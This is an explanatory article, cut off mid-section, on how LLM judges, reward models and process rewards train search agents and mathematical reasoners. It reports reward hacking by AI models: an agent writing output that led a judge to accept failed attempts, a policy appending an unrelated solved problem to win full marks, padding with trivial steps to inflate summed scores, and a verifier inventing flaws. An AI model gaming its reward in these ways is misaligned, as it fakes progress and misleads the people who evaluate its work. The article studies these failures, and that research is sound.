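# LLM judges and reward models as training signals for search agents, reasoning steps and citations

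## How a model's verdict becomes a training signal

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by writing out some reasoning, calling a search or browsing tool, reading the results, and repeating these steps until it settles on an answer. Developers usually make one by further training a general-purpose language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a scorer rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The full record of one attempt, with its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer, is called a trajectory.

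Developers increasingly use another language model as the scorer. Simple code can compare an answer with a known date, but it cannot decide whether a web page supports the sentence that cites it, or whether a long report covers its subject. A model makes those decisions, and developers train the policy on its verdicts. Training can make these verdicts less reliable than they would be in ordinary grading, because repeated updates push the policy toward higher scores whether or not its work improves.

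### One question, five places to score

Researchers call a question multi-hop when the agent must find each fact before it can search for the next. Here is an example with invented places: "One architect designed both the Orlen lighthouse and the concert hall in Vask. In what year did the railway reach the town where she was born?"

An agent might first search for the architect of the lighthouse and find a page naming Marta Veld. A second search confirms that Veld also designed the concert hall. A third gives her birthplace, Tarnholm, and a fourth finds a local-history page that dates Tarnholm's railway to 1874. The agent then answers "1874" with a short explanation that links to the pages it used.

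*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent's trajectory as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. The last action is the final response, which has no observation after it. The agent has three tools, which search the web, open a page and find a keyword on the open page. A developer could attach a score at almost any point in the sequence.

| Part of the trajectory | In the example | What a score there could measure |
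|---|---|---|
| Query | "Orlen lighthouse architect" | Whether the search turns up something useful and new |
| Retrieved page | The local-history page on Tarnholm | Whether the page contains a fact the question depends on |
| Reasoning step | "Veld was born in Tarnholm, so the missing fact is Tarnholm's railway date" | Whether the step follows from what the agent has read |
| Citation | The link behind "the railway reached Tarnholm in 1874" | Whether the page states or entails the claim |
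| Final answer | "1874" | Whether it agrees with the reference answer |

A score that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. A score for an intermediate step, such as a query or a line of reasoning, is a process reward. Citations don't fit neatly into either category because they appear in the final response, but checking one means going back to a page from earlier in the trajectory.

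Process rewards carry more information than outcome rewards but take more work to produce. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), notes that they require reliable labels for individual steps and a clear definition of a step, neither of which outcome rewards need. Steps are easier to define for a search agent, where each round of search is a natural unit, than for free-form prose reasoning, which has no natural divisions.

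### Rules, reward models and judges

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), sorts reward sources into fixed rules, models trained on labelled data, and language models that act as judges.

String matching is the usual rule for question answering. The software extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference, and returns 1 or 0. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. However, it needs a reference answer, which most open-ended tasks don't have. It can also reject a correct answer because of its wording. For example, "the railway came in 1874" fails an exact match with "1874".

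A reward model is a model that developers have trained to output a score. In the common recipe, people or another model compare two answers to the same question, and training pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the rejected one. The standard loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

loss = −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where R is the reward model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, σ is about 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, σ is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score of 7 means nothing except in comparison with other scores. A process reward model, or PRM, outputs a score for each step, given the question and the steps before it.

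A judge needs no training of its own. The developer prompts an existing language model with the question, the output and instructions, and the model returns a verdict. The developer can change the criteria by editing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.2 as a judge even to check final answers, where string matching would have been possible.

These categories overlap. Some reward models write a critique before they give a score, which makes them similar to a judge. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, learned from labels that a rule had produced, so it is a learned imitation of an answer checker. The practical difference is probably in how each one fails. A developer can read a rule and work out what it will miss, but can't do the same with a trained scorer or a prompted judge.

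### From scores to weights

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that much of the work on search agents now uses. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and reinforces outputs that earn more than predicted. That second model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO replaces its prediction with the average reward from a group of attempts by the policy at the same question.

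Each attempt then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy attempts the Tarnholm question eight times and two attempts end in "1874". Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 1.5; dividing by seven and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.463. Each rewarded attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.463, or about +1.62. Each of the others has −0.25 / 0.463, or about −0.54. (Code that divides by eight gets +1.73 and −0.58 instead.)

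The advantages depend on how difficult the question is. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is +2.47 and the seven failures get −0.35 each. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says GRPO often runs with many samples per question because each attempt's advantage depends on the other attempts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Work on search agents, where one attempt can involve a series of tool calls, tends to use fewer, such as 8 in *Chaining the Evidence*.

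The update changes the probabilities of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Under an outcome reward, every token the policy wrote in an attempt is assigned that attempt's advantage. The algorithm makes the tokens of a +1.62 attempt more likely and those of a −0.54 attempt less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits the update by no longer reinforcing a change in a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, from its value when the policy wrote the attempt. The KL term also limits the update, by adding a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy of itself.

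A search trajectory includes the contents of retrieved pages, which the policy did not write. Reinforcing those tokens would train the policy to produce encyclopedia articles, so developers mask them by having the update skip every token copied from a tool result. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask, and masking raised its average score over seven question-answering datasets from 0.343 to 0.431.

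GRPO also has a version for process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every attempt, and the algorithm normalises all those scores together using their mean and standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end. If an attempt has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.8, the tokens of the first step get +0.3, those of the second −0.2 and those of the third +0.8. Training therefore discourages the weak second step, even though the attempt's total score is positive. The weak step also lowers the advantage of the good step before it.

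### Search-R1, the outcome-only baseline

Search-R1 is the main baseline for later work on search agents, and it uses a very simple reward. The model is prompted to put its reasoning, search queries and final answer between separate pairs of markers. Whenever a query appears, the software fetches the top three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds them to the trajectory and lets the model continue, for at most four actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for queries, passages or reasoning. Jin and colleagues decided against a trained reward model because of the computation it requires and because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

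This reward was enough to teach a model to search. The Search-R1 model averaged 0.431, compared with 0.304 for the same family of model when it received retrieved passages before answering, and 0.276 for a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search tool. Asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the fragrance "Curious", the model without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The Search-R1 model looked up the fragrance, found Britney Spears, then looked up Spears and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran one more search on McComb before answering, although the reward did not require this check.

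Those headline figures come from PPO, Search-R1's default. GRPO learned faster in the same experiments, but its reward collapsed after many steps. GRPO scored well below PPO on one of the four models (0.350 against 0.431) and about 0.01 above it on the other three.

An outcome reward compresses a long trajectory into a single number, so every step gets the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026), a proposal for adding step-level supervision to GRPO, points out. If an attempt at the Tarnholm question identifies Veld, confirms both buildings, finds the birthplace, and then misreads 1874 as 1847, every token gets an advantage of −0.54, including those in the three good queries. If a successful attempt includes two wasted searches, those searches get +1.62 too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, add that the policy has to finish a whole chain of reasoning before it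 gets any feedback on an error near the start.

It is unclear how much this matters. Over many attempts, good queries should turn up more often in successes than in failures, and the undeserved credit and blame should mostly cancel. The signal would then be noisy and slow, but it would point the right way. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* offers evidence that the slowness is substantial. Its process-trained agent beat Search-R1 after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with Search-R1's 90,000. However, that agent learned from trajectories generated by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) held the data, code and search corpus fixed and compared Search-R1's outcome-only reward with three ways of assigning credit to steps. The outcome-only reward had the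 best average in three of five settings.

The same experiments also partly support the complaint. At matched points in the trajectories, queries written by the policy trained on outcomes alone retrieved 37.2 percent of the documents needed, compared with 41.7 percent for the untrained model's queries. Rewarding answers had not made the model better at writing queries, at least by this measure.

The other weakness is that a right answer earns full reward however the agent reached it, and more data does not average this out. Zhao and colleagues found that the Wikipedia copy used by Search-R1 and many of its successors lacks a large number of articles. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions in their study, it did not contain the supporting documents. A policy that depended on retrieval should have failed those questions, but the policy answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including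 831 that it answered correctly in every attempt. Those 831 had no effect on training, because GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group succeeds. On the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, GRPO reinforced right answers over wrong ones even though the evidence was missing for both.

Some of those answers may have come from other passages that contained the fact, but memory is the more likely source. Retraining on a completed corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points, a larger difference than those between the training methods. When the researchers instead removed the unanswerable questions, the choice of corpus made almost no difference.

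An agent can also get the full reward while ignoring part of the question. In the Tarnholm example, it could look up who designed the concert hall, skip the lighthouse, and go straight to the architect's birthplace. It would reach 1874 with fewer searches and earn the same +1.62 as the attempt that checked both buildings. The answer is correct here, but if the concert hall had two architects and only one of them built lighthouses, the same shortcut would produce a confident wrong answer. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues observed agents drifting toward such shortcuts under outcome-only training.

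### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Guessing and skipping checks are mild cases. In severe cases, the reward rises while the work gets worse.

The problem arises because the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no plan that scores higher on it cleans fewer rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom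 and kitchen. Leaving things out of a reward is therefore harmless unless the omitted things together can outweigh something the reward does count.

Safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every possible policy is available, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is constant. If each policy is a point in a space and each reward is an uphill direction, some step raises one reward and lowers the other unless the two directions coincide.

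The result shows only that a bad step exists, not that training will find it. The paper also describes its definition as conservative. If the set of policies is finite, useful safe proxies always exist.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. The everyday meaning is broader, since it includes cases where the score rises but quality stays the same. The paper's definition helps explain how hacking happens. The correlation holds for what the base policy normally does, but optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour, and proxy and true reward can differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches.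 A judge's agreement with human graders on the untrained model's answers therefore doesn't show that it will agree with them on the trained model's answers.

GRPO can amplify a judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard question are wrong and the judge mistakenly accepts one. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.47, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat what was in it. Later updates will tend to cancel the effect if the mistake was random. But if something about the text caused the mistake, and the policy can produce similar text again, the next group will contain more of it.

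A model can exploit even a fixed rule if the rule checks too little. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table and write out the resulting twelve-digit string, but the automatic check covers only the last two digits. A model that works out the final pair and fills in the rest at random gets the same reward as one that does the whole task. Judges have additional weaknesses because the policy can influence their verdicts through what it writes. During training on search scenarios for the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to produce output that led the judge to accept failed attempts.

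Reward hacking often comes late in training. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward first rise together, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers have since measured similar curves for language models trained against judges. The collapse is easy to miss because the early progress is real and the proxy reward rises throughout. To detect it, a developer needs a gold measure, a more trusted check on quality that is kept out of the training loop.

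## Judging reasoning one step at a time

Step scores address a weakness of outcome rewards, which give every step of an attempt the same credit or blame. Most research on step scores comes from mathematics, where solutions divide into steps fairly easily and software can check the final answer.

### How a step score is made

Take a small word problem. A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls at 2 crowns apiece. How much money does the baker take? A model writes:

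1. 12 × 8 = 96 rolls.
2. Three quarters of 96 is 64.
3. 64 × 2 = 128 crowns.

Step 2 is wrong because three quarters of 96 is 72. The right answer is 144 crowns. An outcome reward gives the whole solution 0. A good process reward model (PRM) gives step 1 a high score and step 2 a low one.

To build a PRM, developers split many solutions into steps, label each step as right or wrong, and train a language model to predict the labels. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source toolkit, uses a common method. It places a special marker after every step and trains the model to write "+" or "−" there. The step's score is the probability of "+" divided by the combined probability of "+" and "−". For example, if "+" has a probability of 0.12 and "−" has 0.28, the step scores 0.3. An outcome reward model (ORM) instead learns to predict whether the final answer is correct, as *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in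 Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) sets out.

Developers use step scores to rank finished solutions, steer a model as it writes, or reward it during training. Ranking requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number, and an average can hide one fatal error in a long solution. If the baker's three steps score 0.95, 0.30 and 0.90, their average is 0.72, but their minimum is 0.30 and their product is 0.26.

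A score of 0.9 can also come from a scorer that is sure of itself or from one that is close to guessing. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) separates these cases by having the scorer output a second number, κ, that rises with its confidence. The adjusted score is

s = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

where μ is the ordinary score. With μ at 0.9, a step with a κ of 2 drops to 0.81, while a step with a κ of 50 drops only to 0.88.

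Ranking and steering put much less pressure on the scorer's mistakes than training does, because they only choose among things the policy already writes.

### Labels from human markers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of step labels and answer labels on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw a problem, its reference solution and a solution by a 70-billion-parameter model. They were asked to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from there on as incorrect. Step 3 of the baker's solution would count as incorrect under this rule, even though 64 × 2 is 128. The researchers removed about a fifth of the data because annotators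 disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and the "trace error", the share of solutions with a correct final answer that had at least one wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a scorer helped select one. Selection with the PRM gave a final-answer error of 14.1 percent and a trace error of 3.5 percent. Selection with an ORM, which needed no human step labels, gave 14.8 and 4.4 percent. The difference in trace error is well within the noise. The PRM's trace error would be 0.5 percent if both raters had to agree on an error, and 6.5 percent if one was enough.

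The ORM did so well because it had partly learned to judge steps, as a PRM does. Its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had been trained on. A wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting wrong steps helps a model predict whether the answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to this dataset.

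Training showed a larger contrast. Starting from a prompted model, the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned it on its own best solutions. Choosing solutions with the right final answer gave a trace error of 12.4 percent, even after an ORM selected among the results. Choosing the solutions the ORM preferred lowered trace error to 5.5 percent. A learned scorer therefore improved the reasoning more than an answer check did. However, the model went through at most five rounds of fine-tuning, which is much less optimization than in the long reinforcement learning runs that came later.

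Human step labels showed a clearer benefit on harder problems. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels on solutions to competition problems. When picking from 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM got 78.2 percent of a test set right, compared with 72.4 percent for an ORM. However, *MM-PRM* (2025) describes expert marking as slow, expensive and hard to extend to subjects where the markers need specialist knowledge.

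### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) replaced the human markers with automated scoring. The software cuts a solution off after a step and has a model finish it several times. The share of continuations that reach the known answer is an estimate of the step's value, the chance of success from that point.

Suppose that after the baker's step 1, 6 of 8 continuations arrive at 144 crowns. After step 2, only 1 of 8 does, because one continuation rechecks the fraction and corrects it. The estimated value has fallen from 0.75 to 0.125. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, compared several rules for turning such numbers into labels, and the rules disagree about this step:

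- The absolute rule, which follows Math-Shepherd, calls a step good if any continuation succeeds. Since 0.125 is above zero, the false step gets a good label.
- The ratio rule divides the value after the step by the value before it and requires the result to exceed a threshold, such as 0.7. Here the ratio is 0.17, so the step gets a bad label.
- The effective-reward rule looks at the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. With four attempts, that chance falls from 0.996 to 0.414, a change of −0.582. The rule adds a multiple of the change to the step's value. With a multiplier of 0.8 the total is 0.125 − 0.466, or −0.34, and the step gets a bad label.

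The ratio rule does not require progress. A step that lowers the chance of success from 60 to 55 percent has a ratio of 0.92 and passes.

Small samples make these labels noisy. Suppose a harmless step leaves the true chance of success at 75 percent. With eight continuations before and after it, the ratio rule would label it bad about 10 percent of the time. With sixteen, the number Xiong and colleagues used, the error rate falls to about 5 percent.

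Even with more samples, the label measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is true. A correct but unusual step can get a bad label because the model cannot build on it, and a false remark can get a good label because the model ignores it. The method also needs a reference answer and a lot of computation. Labelling took Xiong and colleagues about 14 days on eight A100 processors with their 7-billion-parameter solver. A binary search can save work by sampling from the middle of a solution first and then looking only in the half where the first error must lie. A 16-step solution then needs about four checks instead of 16, provided that solutions rarely recover after an error.

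### Labels from a stronger model

A developer can also ask a capable model to find the first wrong step and train a cheaper scorer on its labels. This needs no human markers and, in principle, no reference answer, but the model has to be good at finding errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) prompted two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, to name the first wrong step in solutions known to contain one. They were right 52 and 48.5 percent of the time on grade-school problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, they were right 33 and 32 percent of the time, against about 22 percent for the best guess based on position alone. A scorer trained on their labels would learn from mostly wrong labels on the hard problems, where step labels would be most useful.

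| Source of labels | What a label records | What it requires | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marking | Whether a person finds a mistake | Skilled markers and time | Markers disagree |
| Sampled continuations | Whether a given model can still reach the answer | A reference answer and many model runs | False steps pass if the model recovers from them |
| A stronger model | Whether that model finds a mistake | A model able to locate errors | The scorer copies the stronger model's errors |

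### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely with rule-based checks on final answers. In an appendix on unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why they gave up on PRMs. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to judge whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, they argued that a policy trained against a PRM will inevitably learn to exploit it. Developers would then have to keep retraining the PRM, which takes computation and complicates the pipeline.

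The appendix gives no measurements for these claims, and it says the failures it reports don't show that the approach can't work. It also describes PRMs as good at reranking finished solutions and helpful for guiding search, but says that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit did not justify the extra resources. That fits the results from 2022 and 2023, where the gains came from ranking or a few rounds of fine-tuning.

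### StepWiser

StepWiser addresses the difficulties of defining steps and labelling them. Xiong and colleagues first taught the solver to divide its own solutions into steps. The usual method is to split at blank lines, which can leave a phrase like "for the second term, we have" as one step and its equation as the next. They instead wrote rules for a "chunk", which should have one purpose, follow a continuous line of logic, and end when the work enters a new phase. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, split correct solutions into chunks by these rules, and they fine-tuned the solver on the results. The 7-billion-parameter solver's solutions then averaged 6.8 steps, down from 9.9, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, stayed at 73.3 percent.

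They then took 40,000 problems that the solver could solve only sometimes, sampled 16 continuations from each chunk, and labelled the chunks with the rules above.

The judge starts from the same model as the solver. It reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't score the analysis itself, so the judge has to learn by trial and error what kind of analysis leads to accurate verdicts.

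In this training, about 70 percent of the labels for the smaller solver were positive under the absolute rule, so a judge could score well by approving nearly everything. The researchers discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal. The judge also tended to give the same verdict in all four of its attempts at a question, which left no difference in reward for GRPO to use. Progress stopped after about 200 updates and resumed when the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 20 to 28 percent, which let unlikely verdicts gain probability faster.

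Xiong and colleagues tested the judge on ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of more than 3,000 solutions in which human experts have marked the first error, if there is one. It draws on four sets of problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiads. A judge gets one accuracy for locating the first error in faulty solutions and another for recognising faultless solutions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

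score = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on faultless) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on faultless)

A judge that approves everything gets 0 and 100 percent, and therefore scores 0. These are the average scores of the 7-billion-parameter judges trained on labels from the ratio rule:

| Version of the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised training | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 47.9 |
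| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning, unbalanced labels | 47.9 |
| Analysis and verdict, reinforcement learning, balanced labels | 60.5 |

The best single judge used the effective-reward rule and scored 61.9, or 64.1 with a majority vote over eight verdicts. Math-Shepherd's own PRM scored 31.5.

Of the two versions that scored 47.9, the judge without an analysis was worse both at recognising faultless solutions and at locating first errors, while the judge with unbalanced labels became too lenient. On grade-school problems, the lenient judge recognised 95.5 percent of faultless solutions, compared with 80 percent for the full version, but located only 42.5 percent of first errors, compared with 66.5 percent. Such a judge would make a poor reward because it would let many bad steps through.

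Writing an analysis helped much less in a smaller judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 36.2 with it and 34.3 without. The label rule also made little difference at that size. All three rules scored between 34.8 and 36.2, whereas in the larger judge the absolute rule scored at least 6 points below the other two. The paper says that labels based on relative progress consistently work better, but its results support this mainly for the larger judge trained with reinforcement learning.

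The judge also improved the solver's answers. In one test, it checked each chunk as the 7-billion-parameter solver wrote it, and the solver had up to five tries at replacing a rejected chunk. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3 to 79.0 percent, but the solver generated around 45 percent more text than it kept, discarding about 295 tokens for every 653 kept. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the solver on the solutions with correct final answers whose chunks scored best. Average accuracy on two test sets rose from 60.1 to 63.0 percent, compared with 60.9 percent when they selected solutions on the final answer alone.

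StepWiser offers a usable definition of a step and better labels than its predecessors, at least for mathematics with known answers. It doesn't settle DeepSeek's objection about exploitation, because Xiong and colleagues used the judge to filter and select, and did not run reinforcement learning on a solver with the judge's scores as the reward.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. They avoided defining a step by having a judge, which they call a verifier, read the entire proof. The verifier lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one.

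Mathematicians scored a set of proofs on this scale, and the verifier trained on their scores. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |predicted score − expert score|. The verifier could therefore earn full reward for giving a 0 to a proof that deserved a 0, even if it made up the flaws it reported.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second check. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades, and its rating became another factor in the verifier's reward. The verifier now received little reward for a correct score supported by invented flaws. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so the improvement partly reflects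 how well the verifier had learned to get high ratings from it.

The verifier then served as the reward for a proof writer, which had to attach an honest assessment to each proof:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-analysis)

A writer that submits a worthless proof and rates it as perfect gets 0. If it rates the proof as worthless and describes the flaws correctly, it gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets the full score of 1.

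As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and checking each reported flaw several times with meta-verification. A proof got the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough analyses with that score passed the checks. If no reported flaw passed, the proof got a 1. They sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, so a model's combined, checked analyses can give better labels than a single verdict from the same model.

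Part of the evaluation is circular. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and a model trained to satisfy a verifier has an advantage when that verifier does the grading. The contest results are more convincing because human experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computation, with a pool of 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 verifications of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

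DeepSeekMath-V2 is the best evidence here that a policy can train against a judge of reasoning and still improve by an outside measure. DeepSeek retrained the judge in every round and accepted the expense, so the result doesn't refute the objection in *DeepSeek-R1* that developers would have to keep retraining it. *VeriGate*, from 2026, still warns that policies can exploit systematic flaws in a PRM when its scores are the main reward.

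### Failed process rewards for deduction

Process rewards can also fail on long chains of deduction, where they should help most. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) built two sets of puzzles that require such chains. In one, the task is to work out the price of a restaurant dish from price comparisons between dishes. In the other, it is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of if-then statements. In about half of the puzzles, the premises do not settle the question, and the correct response is to state that.

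Outcome rewards failed on the price puzzles. All three models in the study, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was correct for the unanswerable puzzles but wrong for all the answerable ones. The models almost never solved an answerable puzzle during training, so GRPO had almost no successful attempts to reinforce. Rewarding correct intermediate steps looks like a natural solution.

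Liu and colleagues tried many ways of scoring individual reasoning steps. They split the reasoning at sentences, at line breaks and at explicit step markers. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately, and also tried a weighted combination of the two. The step scores came from a language-model judge, from rules that matched intermediate values, or from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either set of puzzles.

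The matching rule's failure is the most informative because unreliable labels probably don't explain it. The rule compares a computed price with the true price, so it makes few mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that suitable rewards were very hard to design and that plausible ones differed greatly between the two kinds of puzzle. But their account is a short appendix without figures and covers only small models, so it is weak evidence against process rewards in general.

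Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts was effective, since it always gave GRPO one success to reinforce. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then got 99.3 percent of the price puzzles right, while the other two reached only 65.7 and 60.6 percent. Training on easier puzzles first also worked for two of the three models. Both methods give the policy some successes to learn from without scoring its steps.

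### How well judges find the first error

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that, in the earliest ProcessBench results, existing process reward models mostly failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. The benchmark's creators reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted in this way, averaged 87.9.

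StepWiser's 61.9 is far below that figure, but it is a good score for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and size matters when a judge has to rate every step of millions of attempts. Training clearly helped at that size. StepWiser's best judge located the first error in 70.5 percent of faulty grade-school solutions and 54.4 percent of faulty Omni-MATH solutions. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* located it in 52 and 33 percent, on a different sample of solutions. But a capable reasoning model was already far ahead of both in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. ProcessBench is now probably more useful for comparing small, cheap judges than for testing the limits of the best ones.

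Newer benchmarks test scorers on more than finding the first error. PRMBench requires them to find every error in a solution, and grades them on dimensions labeled simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Because PRMBench is built from PRM800K, which many scorers have trained on, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) left those scorers out of its PRMBench comparison.

Other benchmarks use agent tasks instead of mathematics. Agent Error Bench, one of the tests used in *GPRM* (2026), covers household tasks in a text-based simulation, online shopping and general assistant questions. A judge must find the earliest critical error and, in a harder version, also name the part of the agent responsible for it.

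*AgentProcessBench* (2026) labels the steps of tool-using agents as positive, negative or neutral, whereas the mathematical benchmarks mostly lack a neutral label. The judges it examined in detail had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as positive. A plausible example is a search that finds nothing useful but does no harm. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward, an agent could earn it for searches that contribute nothing to its answer.

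## How models exploit step scores

A PRM scores each step separately, but reinforcement learning has to turn those scores into a reward for the attempt or an advantage for each step. The rule for combining them determines whether a policy gains by adding steps, merging them or leaving them out.

### Sum, mean and minimum

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, because the scorer has found a mistake in the third. The policy then adds five trivial steps, such as restating the question, and each scores 0.95.

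| Rule | Three steps | With five trivial steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The mistake is still there, but the sum has more than tripled and the mean now looks acceptable. In this example, the scorer flagged the faulty step and approved the correct ones, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't solve the problem.

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the total reward over an attempt. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warned that a model can therefore earn a very high total by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposed two remedies, Clip and Delta. Clip limits how much reward high-scoring steps can accumulate. Delta replaces the step scores with the differences between neighbouring steps' scores. In the sum, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the total no longer grows with the number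 of steps.

### Three exploits in ScalePRM

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a judge that comments on each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. It tried several formulas for turning the judge's output into a reward, and how the model exploited the reward depended on the formula.

The simplest reward was the judge's final verdict, 1 or 0. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that it could already solve. On a problem about how many minutes a walk takes, it answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the judge gave it full marks. With the step-checking judges, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. A format rule stopped this by scoring an output 0 unless it contained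 a single answer with nothing after it.

Another reward gave partial credit for steps:

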